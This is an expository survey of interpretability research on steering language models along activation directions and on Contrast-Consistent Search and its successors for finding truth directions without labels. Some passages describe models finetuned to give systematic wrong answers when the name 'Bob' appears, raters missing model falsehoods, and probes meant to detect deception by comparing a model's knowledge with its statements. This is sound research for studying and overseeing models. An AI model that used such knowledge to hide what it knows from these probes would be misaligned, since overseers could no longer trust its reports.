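A direction built from the model's output vocabulary worked better than the difference of means. Galeone and colleagues averaged the output vectors of cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average for confident ones such as "The" and "Paris". The result also separated the questions almost perfectly. On 100 questions about invented things, adding this direction at layers 20 to 25 reduced the share of made-up answers from about 70% to about 40%, and the model still answered all 50 questions about real things. The "failed control" in the paper's title therefore applies fully to the difference of means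 but only partly to this direction.

The researchers built another direction from words that begin refusals. Its cosine similarity with the vocabulary-based detection direction was 0.12, and it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across four models. They consider this a small but consistent link between detection and control. But both directions add "I" and subtract "The", while one adds "It" and the other subtracts "It". If all the word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. The consistency may therefore reflect the choice of words. Galeone and colleagues also found that the cosine doesn't predict whether a behaviour can be steered, so the effects on behaviour are stronger evidence.

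They then rotated the detection direction 15 degrees towards the one for declining and tested it on 115 new questions:

| Questions | Without steering | With the rotated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented names | 40% declined | 73% declined |
| Plausible but invented facts | 13% declined | 60% declined |
| Well-known real facts | 100% correct | 100% correct |
| Obscure real facts | 100% correct | 95% correct |
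| Real names that sound invented | 60% correct | 60% correct |

These effects are large, and steering did little harm to the model's answers to real questions. However, the comparison is with no steering, so it doesn't show that the rotation helped. In a smaller test with 20 invented entities, the model declined 85% of the time with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one question.

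Steering did work in another case with the same model, which normally wraps data in formatting marks. One direction both detected these marks and removed them when added to the activations. None of 100 random directions of equal length did so, and neither did any of 10 directions made from unrelated words. This rules out the explanation that steering doesn't work in this model.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, tested a distinction from behavioural economics. People tend to take more risk after a paper loss and less after a settled one. Using 756 matched pairs, they computed the difference in mean activations between settled and open outcomes at layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B. The resulting direction separated settled from open outcomes in held-out prompts, including prompts from 40 new pairs written by a DeepSeek model. The separation was less clear when the prompts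 asked for a bet or an investment.

They then steered the model on 648 prompts that asked for a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a risk level from 1 to 5. Positive strengths pushed towards "settled":

| Strength | Average change in wager (francs) | Average change in risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| 50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| 75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| 100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
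| 150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

If the direction controlled wagers, steering along it and against it should have had opposite effects, but the average wager rose both times. The median change was zero in every case. Only 473 to 483 of the 648 prompts gave usable pairs of answers, partly because steering disrupted the required format.

In a further test, the model was asked directly whether an outcome was settled or only on paper. It chose "settled" 14.0% of the time without steering, 19.8% at a strength of 100 and 12.0% at −100, and its accuracy stayed near chance. This test used a slightly different direction, and some prompts repeated the instructions by mistake. Still, if steering barely changes the model's answers about the feature itself, the lack of change in its wagers is weak evidence that wagers don't depend on the feature.

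A failed test is more informative when researchers say how large an effect they could have missed. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), small steps along a direction that perfectly separated true from false changed none of the 1,000 answers tested at each strength. This puts the effect at those strengths below 0.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence.

### Directions learned from gradients

The difference of means records where two groups of activations lie, but not how the output responds when an activation changes. A gradient measures that response. If h is the activation and L the loss for predicting the word y after the text x, the gradient is:

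g(x, y) = ∇ₕ L(x, y)

Each number in g is the rate at which the loss changes when the matching number in h increases slightly. In the example at the start of this section, the gradient would be zero for the number that the probe reads.

In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) compared directions computed from activations with directions computed from gradients, using 15 tasks and ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. For gender, for example, they took the same context with "he" and "she" as the next word and averaged the differences in either activations or gradients. They measured control by how much steering one way raised the probability of the intended word and steering the opposite way lowered it. To limit damage, they allowed only steering strengths that kept a score for general text prediction at 99% or more of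 its original value.

Differences of activations were best for detection, and gradient-based methods were best for control. Averaged gradients had about twice the effect of averaged activations when the researchers added each kind of vector to activations in the same way. This advantage largely disappeared when they used all layers instead of choosing one.

Gradients succeed partly because they come from the probability of the next word, which the test also measures, so their success doesn't show that they represent the concept better. Gradients are also available at the position before "he" or "she", where steering has to act, while the difference of activations comes from the pronoun itself because the texts are identical until then. When Drechsel and Herbold moved another method to the earlier position, its average score rose only from 0.050 to 0.075, so position is probably only part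 of the explanation. The test covers a single word, and the effects on longer texts could differ.

### Do later layers undo the change?

Later layers may correct a small change before it reaches the output. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at layer 2 without changing their length and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. Small rotations had almost no effect, but the effect grew quickly once the rotation passed a certain size.

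The researchers then mixed two directions in different proportions. Let a and b be the amounts of each direction in the mixture at which the response crosses a fixed threshold, measured relative to the amount needed when using that direction alone. They fitted the equation:

aᵖ + bᵖ = 1

If p is 2, a mixture has the same effect as the original directions at the same length. If p is larger, the mixture has to be longer to have that effect. The average p in Gemma 2 9B was 2.42 for contrastive directions, compared with 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for average differences between randomly paired texts. Five other models gave similar results for contrastive directions. An equal mixture reaches the threshold at 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times the length needed for one direction, which is only about 6% longer when p is 2.42.

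The models therefore resist small changes along contrastive directions, but slightly less than they resist mixtures. This fits the idea that later layers suppress interference while preserving real features. The researchers acknowledge that it could also reflect a general robustness unrelated to error correction. In preliminary experiments, some directions with a high p didn't behave like features.

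### Why steering fails

In several of these cases, the best-supported explanation is that the direction was wrong. In Gemma 2 2B, the difference of means had the opposite of the intended effect while another direction worked, so the model was able to decline. As with the translation and separating directions, the best vector for classifying activations may not be the best one for changing them. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that on three of four tasks, the difference of means pushed the model the wrong way at most layers. Whether a direction works can therefore depend on the layer where researchers apply it.

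A layer can be the wrong place to steer even if a probe is accurate there. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe could read a feature of Chameleon 7B at layers 0 to 15, but changing the feature had the largest effect at layer 5. Walsh and Barkett steered only at layer 18, so their result doesn't show whether another layer would have worked.

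Correction by later layers would explain why small changes fail, and if it is the cause, larger changes should eventually work. Researchers could test this by measuring whether the added component is still there several layers later. Some of the edits in *MoRFI* (2026) did no apparent harm, even though they were more than twice as large as the change they were meant to reverse. *MoRFI* considers self-repair a possible reason but didn't measure it. Correction doesn't easily explain why a vector would reliably push the model the wrong way.

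The remaining possibility is that the model encodes the feature but doesn't use it for the behaviour. This is the hardest explanation to establish, because a poor choice of direction, layer or strength would produce the same result. The best evidence would be a vector that, at several layers and strengths, clearly changes the model's answers about the feature itself but doesn't change the behaviour. Walsh and Barkett tested whether a vector changed the model's answers about the feature, but the effect was too weak to be conclusive.

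## Finding a truth direction without labels

The difference of means works only if someone knows which statements are true. Burns and colleagues wanted a method that works when nobody knows, because human labels can contain errors and some questions are too hard for people to check. These problems also affect language model training. Imitating human text can teach a model to repeat common misconceptions, and training on human ratings can teach it to write falsehoods that the raters don't notice. A probe trained on faulty labels might likewise learn what people believe instead of what is true.

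Burns and colleagues' alternative, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" can't both be correct, whatever the right answer is. It looks for a direction in the activations with this property. CCS can find truth only if the activations contain it, so the model must be able to answer the question and must work out the answer while processing the text. Burns and colleagues did not know precisely when these conditions hold.

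### How CCS works

CCS has four steps:

1. Write every question with each of its two answers, "Yes" and "No".
2. Run the language model on both texts, record the activations of the last token, and subtract the average for each ending.
3. Turn each centred activation φ̃ into a number between 0 and 1 with a probe, p = σ(θ · φ̃ + c), where σ is the same function as in the mass-mean probe.
4. Adjust the weights θ and the constant c until the average loss over all pairs is as small as possible.

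Only the probe changes during training. If p(yes) is its output for the text that ends in "Yes" and p(no) its output for the other text, the loss for a pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = min{p(yes), p(no)}²

Suppose p(yes) is 0.9 and p(no) is 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, because the two outputs add up to slightly more than 1. The confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, because the smaller output is not quite 0. Other outputs show why CCS needs both terms:

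| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could bring the consistency loss alone to zero by always outputting 0.5, or the confidence loss alone by always outputting 0. The sum of the two losses is zero only if the probe gives 1 to one text in the pair and 0 to the other.

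To answer a question, CCS averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no), since both should equal the probability that the answer is "Yes". In the example, this gives (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the prediction is "Yes". Training starts from random weights and can produce different probes, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, a choice that also needs no labels.

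A probe can have a low loss without tracking truth, most obviously by detecting whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No". Mean subtraction prevents this. In the earlier example with four questions, the first number of each activation was 3 for "Yes" and −3 for "No". Without mean subtraction, a probe with weights (2, 0, 0) and c = 0 outputs σ(6) = 0.9975 for every "Yes" text and σ(−6) = 0.0025 for every "No" text. Its consistency loss is exactly zero and its confidence loss is about 0.000006. Larger weights bring the total arbitrarily close to zero. A probe with weights (0, 2, 0), which tracks truth, has a loss of 0.014, so training would favour the probe that detects the ending. After mean subtraction, the first number is zero in every activation, so the probe that detects the ending outputs 0.5 for every text and has a loss of 0.25.

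### Which side is true?

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, so CCS can't distinguish a probe that outputs 1 for every true text from one that outputs 1 for every false text. It sorts the questions into two groups, but someone still has to determine which group has the answer "Yes".

For simplicity, Burns and colleagues tried both options on each test set and reported the higher accuracy. This step uses labels and means the reported accuracy can't fall below 50%.

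Burns and colleagues also describe a way to fix the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "Paris is in Spain" in different groups. If the groups are right, one statement is true and the other is false, so "Cats are mammals and Paris is in Spain" must be false. The group that this combined statement falls into is the false one. This requires the model to represent the truth of combined statements, and they present it only as possible in principle. Mean subtraction would also need care, because a test set of only such combinations would contain no true statements. Adding the same number of "or" statements, which must be true, would restore the balance.

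### The results of 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models published between 2019 and 2021, so their results provide little evidence of how the method would compare with simply asking a current model. They used ten datasets covering sentiment, news topics, inference, story completion, factual questions and common sense. Nine datasets had 1,000 examples each and one had 500, divided evenly among the possible answers. They trained CCS on 60% of the examples without labels and tested it on the rest.

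"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" compared CCS with two other methods. Calibrated zero-shot prompting picks the answer the model gives the higher probability, using the adjusted cutoff described earlier. Logistic regression, trained with labels on the same activations, served as a ceiling on accuracy.

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Logistic regression with labels |
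|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

*Average accuracy across datasets and prompts. The averages leave out the sixth model, T0, because its training data included nine of the ten datasets.*

CCS was 4 points more accurate than prompting on average, but only about 2 points more accurate when T5 was excluded. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for calibrated prompting. Logistic regression was 12.5 points more accurate than CCS, which shows that the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

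Burns and colleagues then trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. On most datasets, accuracy was close to that of a probe trained on the same dataset. Probes trained on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across datasets, slightly more than the average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. A probe that had only learned which of two answer words is usually correct could not transfer this well, because the datasets use different answer words. But if the researchers chose the direction's sign separately for each test set, as they say they did in their evaluations generally, a direction that pointed towards truth in one dataset and towards falsehood in another would also count as a success.

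*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* also reports an attempt to mislead the models. Each question was preceded by a series of absurd answers, for example that life expectancy in the United States is 10 years and that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. Most models were hardly affected. With UnifiedQA, prompting accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

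Burns and colleagues point out that the model may have been confused by unusual text instead of imitating falsehoods, since a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. This is a problem for the interpretation that the model gave wrong answers while its activations still contained the right ones. CCS was robust when it used activations from UnifiedQA's encoder, which reads the question. With activations from the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the accuracy of prompting. The experiment did not test deliberate deception, and the researchers knew of no existing test for it.

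### A simpler search

If the texts in each pair differ only in their ending and their truth, subtracting the mean should leave differences that vary mainly along the truth direction. The top principal component of these differences should then give that direction without any probe training, as it does in the four-question example.

Burns and colleagues also tested projecting each difference onto the top principal component and sorting the questions by whether the result was positive or negative. Average accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. This gap is small, given that they put the standard error of such averages at no more than about 0.8 points. The averages exclude T0, on which the top component did worse, at 65.3% compared with 77.6% for CCS.

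One weakness of this method is that variance depends on the scale of each number in the activation, as do the angles between directions, and that scale can change without affecting the model's output. Burns and colleagues therefore also looked for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters. They minimised the ratio of the variance within the clusters to the total variance, a ratio that doesn't depend on the scale of the direction. The clustering method reached 70.2% accuracy.

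These three methods choose a direction differently but use the same contrast pairs and mean subtraction. Their accuracy is almost the same, so it probably depends mostly on the pairs and much less on the particular loss in CCS.

### Confidence and consistency inside a variance

The top principal component looks like a method with no notion of logic, but its objective contains close relatives of both CCS losses. For a direction w of length 1, let a and b be the projections of the centred "Yes" and "No" activations from the same pair. Both have an average of zero, so the variance of their difference is the average of (a − b)². Writing E for the average over all pairs, we get:

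Var(a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab]

The terms E[a²] and E[b²] are large when projections are far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The term −2E[ab] is large when the two projections in a pair have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. For example, a pair with projections of 2 and −2 contributes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16, while a pair with two projections of 2 contributes 4 + 4 − 8 = 0.

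EleutherAI derives the same result with covariance matrices and concludes that the method is better motivated than it first appears. The method still isn't equivalent to CCS, because σ limits how much any one pair can contribute to the CCS loss, while a pair's contribution to the variance has no limit. A pair with a difference of 10 along w contributes as much to the variance as 25 pairs with a difference of 2.

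Vicidomini checked whether a few large differences determined the result for pairs of true and false statements. Rescaling all the differences to the same length barely changed the main direction in four models, where the new direction had a cosine similarity of between 0.966 and 0.984 with the original.

### When to centre the differences

As mentioned earlier, the standard calculation of the top principal component subtracts the average difference, which removes the ending anyway. This average is μ_yes − μ_no, so the result is exactly the same as with separate mean subtraction:

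[φ(x_yes) − φ(x_no)] − (μ_yes − μ_no) = [φ(x_yes) − μ_yes] − [φ(x_no) − μ_no]

The right-hand side is the difference between the centred activations.

Centring can be harmful if each difference is the true statement's activation minus the false one's, as in Vicidomini. If truth contributes d to true statements and −d to false ones, the average difference contains 2d, and subtracting it would remove the truth signal. Vicidomini therefore finds the main direction without centring. This works because the two statements in a pair end in the same token, so centring isn't needed to remove the effect of different endings.

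Without centring, it doesn't matter which statement in a pair is labelled "true". The calculation uses only the sum of the matrices δᵢδᵢᵀ, where δᵢ is the difference for pair i. Swapping the two statements changes δᵢ to −δᵢ, but (−δᵢ)(−δᵢ)ᵀ = δᵢδᵢᵀ, so the direction stays the same except possibly for its sign. With centring, the labelling does matter, because swapping the statements in a pair changes the average that is subtracted.

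Vicidomini points out that a method can avoid labels at one stage and use them at another. Writing these pairs still requires knowing the facts. The "Yes"/"No" design doesn't require that knowledge, but both studies used labels to set the direction's sign and measure accuracy.

The top direction also does not always represent truth. Vicidomini tested a small Qwen model on a mix of affirmative statement pairs and negated statement pairs. The top direction had a cosine similarity of 0.157 with a general truth direction, and 0.959 with a direction that points towards truth for affirmative statements and towards falsehood for negated ones. The latter direction reflects whether the claim would be true without the "not".

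### What CCS optimises

CCS and the top principal component also make their predictions in the same way, as Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, showed. The average of p(yes) and 1 − p(no) is above 0.5 exactly when p(yes) is greater than p(no). Since σ always increases, this happens exactly when:

θ · (φ̃(x_yes) − φ̃(x_no)) > 0

The constant c no longer appears, so CCS classifies a question only by the difference within its pair. It can succeed even if no plane separates the individual true and false texts.

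Fry and colleagues also warn against treating the probe's outputs as probabilities. With UnifiedQA and a dataset of yes/no questions, the outputs were much closer to 0 and 1 in the encoder than in the decoder, but the probe was 52.3% accurate in the encoder and 97.8% accurate in the decoder. So the 0.85 in the earlier example does not mean there is an 85% chance that the answer is "Yes".

To find out what CCS optimises, they designed a simpler loss. A probe can give the two texts in a pair very different outputs only if their projections are far apart and not both far out on the same side of zero, where σ is almost flat. The new loss therefore rewards large differences and penalises large sums:

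L = λE[(a + b)²] − (1 − λ)E[(a − b)²]

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Multiplying out the squares gives:

L = 2E[ab] − (1 − 2λ)(E[a²] + E[b²])

At λ = 0, minimising this loss gives the top principal component. At λ = 0.5, the confidence terms disappear and only consistency remains.

Fry and colleagues compared the methods on five datasets, using DeBERTa, GPT-Neo and both parts of UnifiedQA:

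| Method | Average accuracy | Cosine similarity with CCS |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 71.1% | 0.78 |
| New loss, λ chosen to resemble CCS | 71.8% | 0.63 |
| New loss, λ chosen for accuracy | 75.6% | 0.38 |
| Top principal component | 73.1% | 0.17 |
| Random directions | 63.9% | 0.02 |
| Probe trained with labels | 86.7% | 0.36 |

*The value of 0.78 for CCS compares different training runs with one another.*

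CCS directions varied from run to run, so a similarity of 0.63 is fairly high. It suggests that CCS strikes some balance between large differences and small sums. The 75.6% result relied on labels, because the researchers needed them to choose λ. The top principal component beat CCS on average here, but in the UnifiedQA decoder it reached 75.3%, compared with 83.1% for CCS.

The accuracy of random directions in the table shows how much the contrast pairs accomplish before any search begins. If the centred differences vary only along truth, almost any direction classifies every question correctly once someone has chosen the sign. In the example with four questions, any direction whose second number isn't zero would work. Random directions reach about 64% on these datasets, so that is the proper baseline for CCS, rather than 50%. Fry and colleagues likewise conclude that CCS succeeds because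 of the contrast pairs and that the exact form of the loss is not essential.

### Adding paraphrases and labels

In 2023, a team at EleutherAI and elsewhere tried to make the search more reliable by building on the variance formula. Their method, VINC-S, gives confidence and consistency separate weights and adds two terms. The first, paraphrase invariance, penalises directions along which paraphrases of the same statement have different projections, since rewording a statement shouldn't change whether it is true. The second, which is optional, uses any available labels to favour directions that separate the average true statement from the average false one.

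Each term has the form wᵀAw for some matrix A, so their weighted sum does too. The unit vector w that maximises this sum is the eigenvector of the combined matrix with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Unlike CCS, this calculation doesn't depend on random starting weights, but it still doesn't determine the sign of the direction, because w and −w give the same value.

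The EleutherAI team tested VINC-S on "quirky" models, which Mallen and Belrose (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. These models were finetuned to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared in the prompt, but they answered truthfully when "Alice" appeared instead. The team fitted directions on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on harder ones with "Bob". This test is closer to the original aim of CCS than tests on ordinary datasets are, because the model's own answers are wrong in a known way.

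The best versions of VINC-S had an average AUC of 0.648 across all layers, compared with 0.63 for the difference of means and 0.611 for the top principal component. The team called the project's empirical work largely unsuccessful. The variance term helped, the paraphrase invariance term may have helped slightly, and the consistency term hurt performance. One limitation is that the team took activations from the token of an appended answer, a position for which the models had received no extra training.

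### Consistency relative to variance

Two years later, *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* reexamined why CCS needs both losses. Schouten and Bloem trained probes on layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, using 30 random starts for each of nine datasets. On five datasets where CCS worked reliably, they removed one loss at a time:

| Dataset | Both losses | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
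| Number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| Spanish–English translations | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| Locations of cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon reviews | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDB film reviews | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency loss gave CCS its name, but removing it lowered accuracy only slightly. The original explanation for the confidence loss was that it stopped the probe from always outputting 0.5. Schouten and Bloem tested this by blocking that solution in other ways. They fixed the length of the weight vector and excluded directions along which the training activations didn't vary. Even with both changes, training with the consistency loss alone reached only 58% to 74% accuracy, so the confidence loss must do something besides preventing constant outputs of 0.5.

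Their explanation is that consistency means little along a direction where activations barely vary. Suppose the two projections in a pair are both 0.01. The probe then outputs about 0.5025 twice, and the consistency loss is only 0.000025, although the projections agree completely instead of being opposite. If the projections are 2.2 and −1.8, the outputs are 0.900 and 0.142, and the consistency loss is 0.0018. The consistency loss therefore prefers the useless direction. A better measure compares the sum of the projections with their size:

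(a + b)² / (a² + b²)

This ratio is 0 if the projections are exactly opposite and 2 if they are identical. It is 2 for the useless direction and 0.02 for the good one.

The confidence loss avoids the problem indirectly by favouring directions with high variance. On IMDB, probes trained with this loss alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the top principal component of the activations themselves. Favouring high variance usually helps, but it biases CCS towards prominent features even when truth is not one of them.

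Schouten and Bloem therefore measure consistency relative to variance, in two ways. One minimises the ratio above, with the numerator and denominator each summed over all pairs. The other subtracts the variance instead of dividing by it:

E[(a + b)²] − E[a² + b²] = 2E[ab]

This is Fry and colleagues' loss with λ = 0.5. In both versions, the solution is an eigenvector, so finding it doesn't require random initialization.

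Using −2E[ab] instead of the variance of a − b matters when another feature has a high variance. Suppose a and b are 2 and −2 along the truth direction, or the reverse. Along another direction, they are unrelated and each have a variance of 10. The difference a − b then has a variance of 16 along the truth direction and 20 along the other, so its top principal component would be the other direction. But −2E[ab] is 8 along the truth direction and 0 along the other.

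Something like this may have happened when Schouten and Bloem read activations at the full stop instead of the answer:

| Dataset and token | CCS: lowest, median, highest | Top principal component | Subtracting variance | Dividing by variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, answer | 94, 94, 94 | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Amazon reviews, full stop | 92, 93, 93 | 53 | 93 | 93 |
| Cities, full stop | 98, 98, 99 | 51 | 99 | 99 |
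| Number comparisons, full stop | 92, 92, 92 | 56 | 93 | 94 |
| SNLI, answer | 49, 86, 90 | 77 | 82 | 73 |
| RTE, full stop | 45, 57, 68 | 58 | 58 | 56 |

*Accuracy in percent. SNLI and RTE ask whether one sentence follows from another.*

In the three rows where the top principal component was close to chance, a lower component still predicted truth. The second component was 97% accurate on cities and 92% on Amazon reviews, and the fourth was 94% accurate on number comparisons. The differences therefore contained information about truth, but something else accounted for more of their variance.

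The eigenvector methods matched CCS where CCS was stable, and otherwise mostly fell between its best and worst runs. They are therefore more predictable than CCS, but not clearly more accurate. A single CCS training run on SNLI might reach an accuracy anywhere from 49% to 90%.

These results seem to conflict with those for VINC-S, where the consistency term hurt performance, but the two studies measured different things. Schouten and Bloem tested directions on the same kind of text they came from, while the EleutherAI team tested whether directions still worked when the model gave false answers. Relative consistency may help isolate what differs within a set of pairs without helping the resulting direction work in another setting.

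In the earlier example with activations ±(1, 0) + u(1, 1), the top principal component of the differences is the translation direction, (1, 0), while the ratio method finds the separating direction, (1, −1). Schouten and Bloem had hoped to get one of these directions from the sums and the other from the differences, but their eigenvector methods return the same direction from both. Both directions work for classifying pairs, because u cancels in the difference, so the separating direction is better only for single statements.

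### Sentiment first, truth second

An eigenvector calculation returns several directions, each with an eigenvalue. If the pairs isolate one feature, one eigenvalue should stand out. One did for Amazon reviews, but the eigenvalues for SNLI fell off more gradually. Schouten and Bloem found this gradual decline on the datasets where CCS was unreliable, and researchers can check for it without labels.

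On COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, CCS usually did little better than chance at the answer token. Each example gives an event and two possible causes or effects, and the model has to choose the more plausible one. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the options are that the guests were gracious and that they went hungry. A few of the 30 CCS runs reached about 68% accuracy, so the model seemed to have some relevant information that the search usually failed to find.

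Two eigenvalues stood out. To interpret the first direction, Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the largest projections. Unpleasant options, such as guests going hungry or a scientist fabricating data, had high values, and pleasant ones had low values. The direction seemed to track sentiment, because the two options in COPA often differ in tone as well as in plausibility. The second direction predicted the correct option with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run.

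The evidence for sentiment comes from reading extreme examples, not from a separate test with sentiment labels. The evidence for the second direction is a little stronger, because the second principal component of the differences was also 71% accurate. But identifying the second direction as the useful one required labels, because a researcher could not tell from the eigenvalues which of the two promising directions was truth.

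Schouten and Bloem deliberately looked for several directions. They wrote four versions of statements about cities by varying the country and whether the statement contained "not", then compared all six pairs of versions. The first direction separated true statements from false ones, the second separated statements by whether the country was correct, regardless of the "not", and the third separated affirmative statements from negated ones. In Vicidomini's experiment, the top direction instead resembled Schouten and Bloem's second. The two experiments used different models and pairs, so the order in which such directions appear does not reliably identify truth.

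### Later searches

Some recent work leaves CCS largely unchanged. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still uses both losses and the averaged prediction. In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested the original method on Llama 3.1 and got the unreliable results described earlier. They still used labels outside training, both to pick the layer where CCS had worked best on ordinary maths problems and to choose the sign that gave the higher AUC.

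*Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, applies the idea of consistency without looking for a direction. As Canavan and colleagues explain, the method searches for a set of true/false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Researchers can then train the model on these labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues describe the method as competitive with training on human labels for common misconceptions, maths and the helpfulness of answers. It relies on the model's output probabilities, whereas Burns and colleagues used activations because they didn't want to depend on correct outputs.

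Even after researchers fix the sign correctly in one context, it can be wrong in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that CCS usually labelled questions better than chance when nothing preceded them, but after a long conversation it usually did worse than chance on questions related to that conversation. Accuracy below chance means the direction still carried some information about the answers, but with the sign reversed.

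## Whether the direction found is the model's knowledge

CCS looks for a property that is opposite for the two texts in a pair. Truth is one such property, but there are others. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) concluded that CCS finds whatever feature is most prominent in the activations, which may or may not be knowledge. They had hoped to use CCS to detect deception by comparing a model's knowledge with its statements. They define a model's knowledge as the information about the world that lets it make successful predictions.

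### Any yes-or-no property has a perfect probe

The first theorem of Farquhar and colleagues shows that a probe can reach zero CCS loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. The loss is zero when the probe outputs 1 for one text in each pair and 0 for the other. A probe meets this condition if it outputs 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when the question mentions an animal, and the reverse when it doesn't.

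| Question | Correct answer | Mentions an animal? | p(yes) | p(no) | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | No | 0 | 1 | No |
| Is the Sun a star? | Yes | No | 0 | 1 | No |

For the question about the Sun, the consistency loss is [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 and the confidence loss is min{0, 1}² = 0, so the total loss is as low as it can be even though the answer is wrong. There are eight ways to answer three yes-or-no questions, and for each of them there is a probe with zero loss.

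A real probe's loss never quite reaches zero, because σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1. The second theorem covers such probes. For any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives exactly those answers and has the same loss. To construct it, we replace both outputs p with 1 − p for every question where the first probe's answer differs from the one we want. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "Yes" to "No" but leaves the consistency loss at 0.01.

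The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because it rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prove the theorem for a symmetric version, which also includes 1 − p(yes) and 1 − p(no) in the minimum and gives 0.01 both before and after the change. They also used this version in their experiments.

Neither theorem shows that a linear probe can express such a classifier, or that training would find it. On the training questions, however, a linear probe can usually produce almost any pattern of answers when, for example, 600 pairs give only 1,200 activations in a space of 4,000 dimensions. The probe would not reproduce that pattern on new questions unless the activations encoded the property.

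CCS may still find the model's knowledge, but the theorems show that if it does, the loss alone can't be the reason. The result must also depend on which features the model, the prompt and the training procedure make easy to find, and Farquhar and colleagues see no principled reason why those features should be knowledge.

### Random words and Alice's opinions

To find out what the search picks up, the researchers added distractors to the prompts. They tested DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with the top principal component and with k-means, which sorts the differences into two clusters. They trained each method 50 times and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues kept only the CCS probe with the lowest loss.

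In the first experiment, the two prompts in each pair contained the same IMDB film review, followed by "Between positive and negative, the sentiment of this example is" and a different one of the two labels. The researchers added "Banana" to both prompts in a random half of the pairs and "Shed" to both prompts in the other half. All three methods identified the sentiment of the reviews well in Chinchilla before these words were added, but accuracy on sentiment fell to 50% afterward. The top principal component and k-means now separated "Banana" from "Shed", and so did many of the CCS runs, with 100% accuracy. The CCS runs differed only in their random starting weights.

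The strength of the effect varied by dataset and model. Results were similar on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, although accuracy there was low even without the extra words. On DBpedia, where the task is to choose a text's topic, the correct answer was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the random word, and the top principal component and k-means mostly found the correct answer. T5-FLAN-XXL was generally less affected, but some CCS runs still found the random word.

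The second experiment replaced "Banana" with a more natural distractor, the opinion of a character named Alice. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a review, followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, and then "I think it is" with a label. In Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment, this time with little variation between CCS runs. One mention of her opinion was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but the researchers had to repeat it several times for T5-FLAN-XXL.

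This experiment is strong evidence that the search can miss the sentiment of a review, but weaker evidence that it found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the direction might only track whether the two sentiment words in the text are the same or different. The prompt also suggests that the label will agree with Alice's opinion, so the direction could reflect which label the model predicts.

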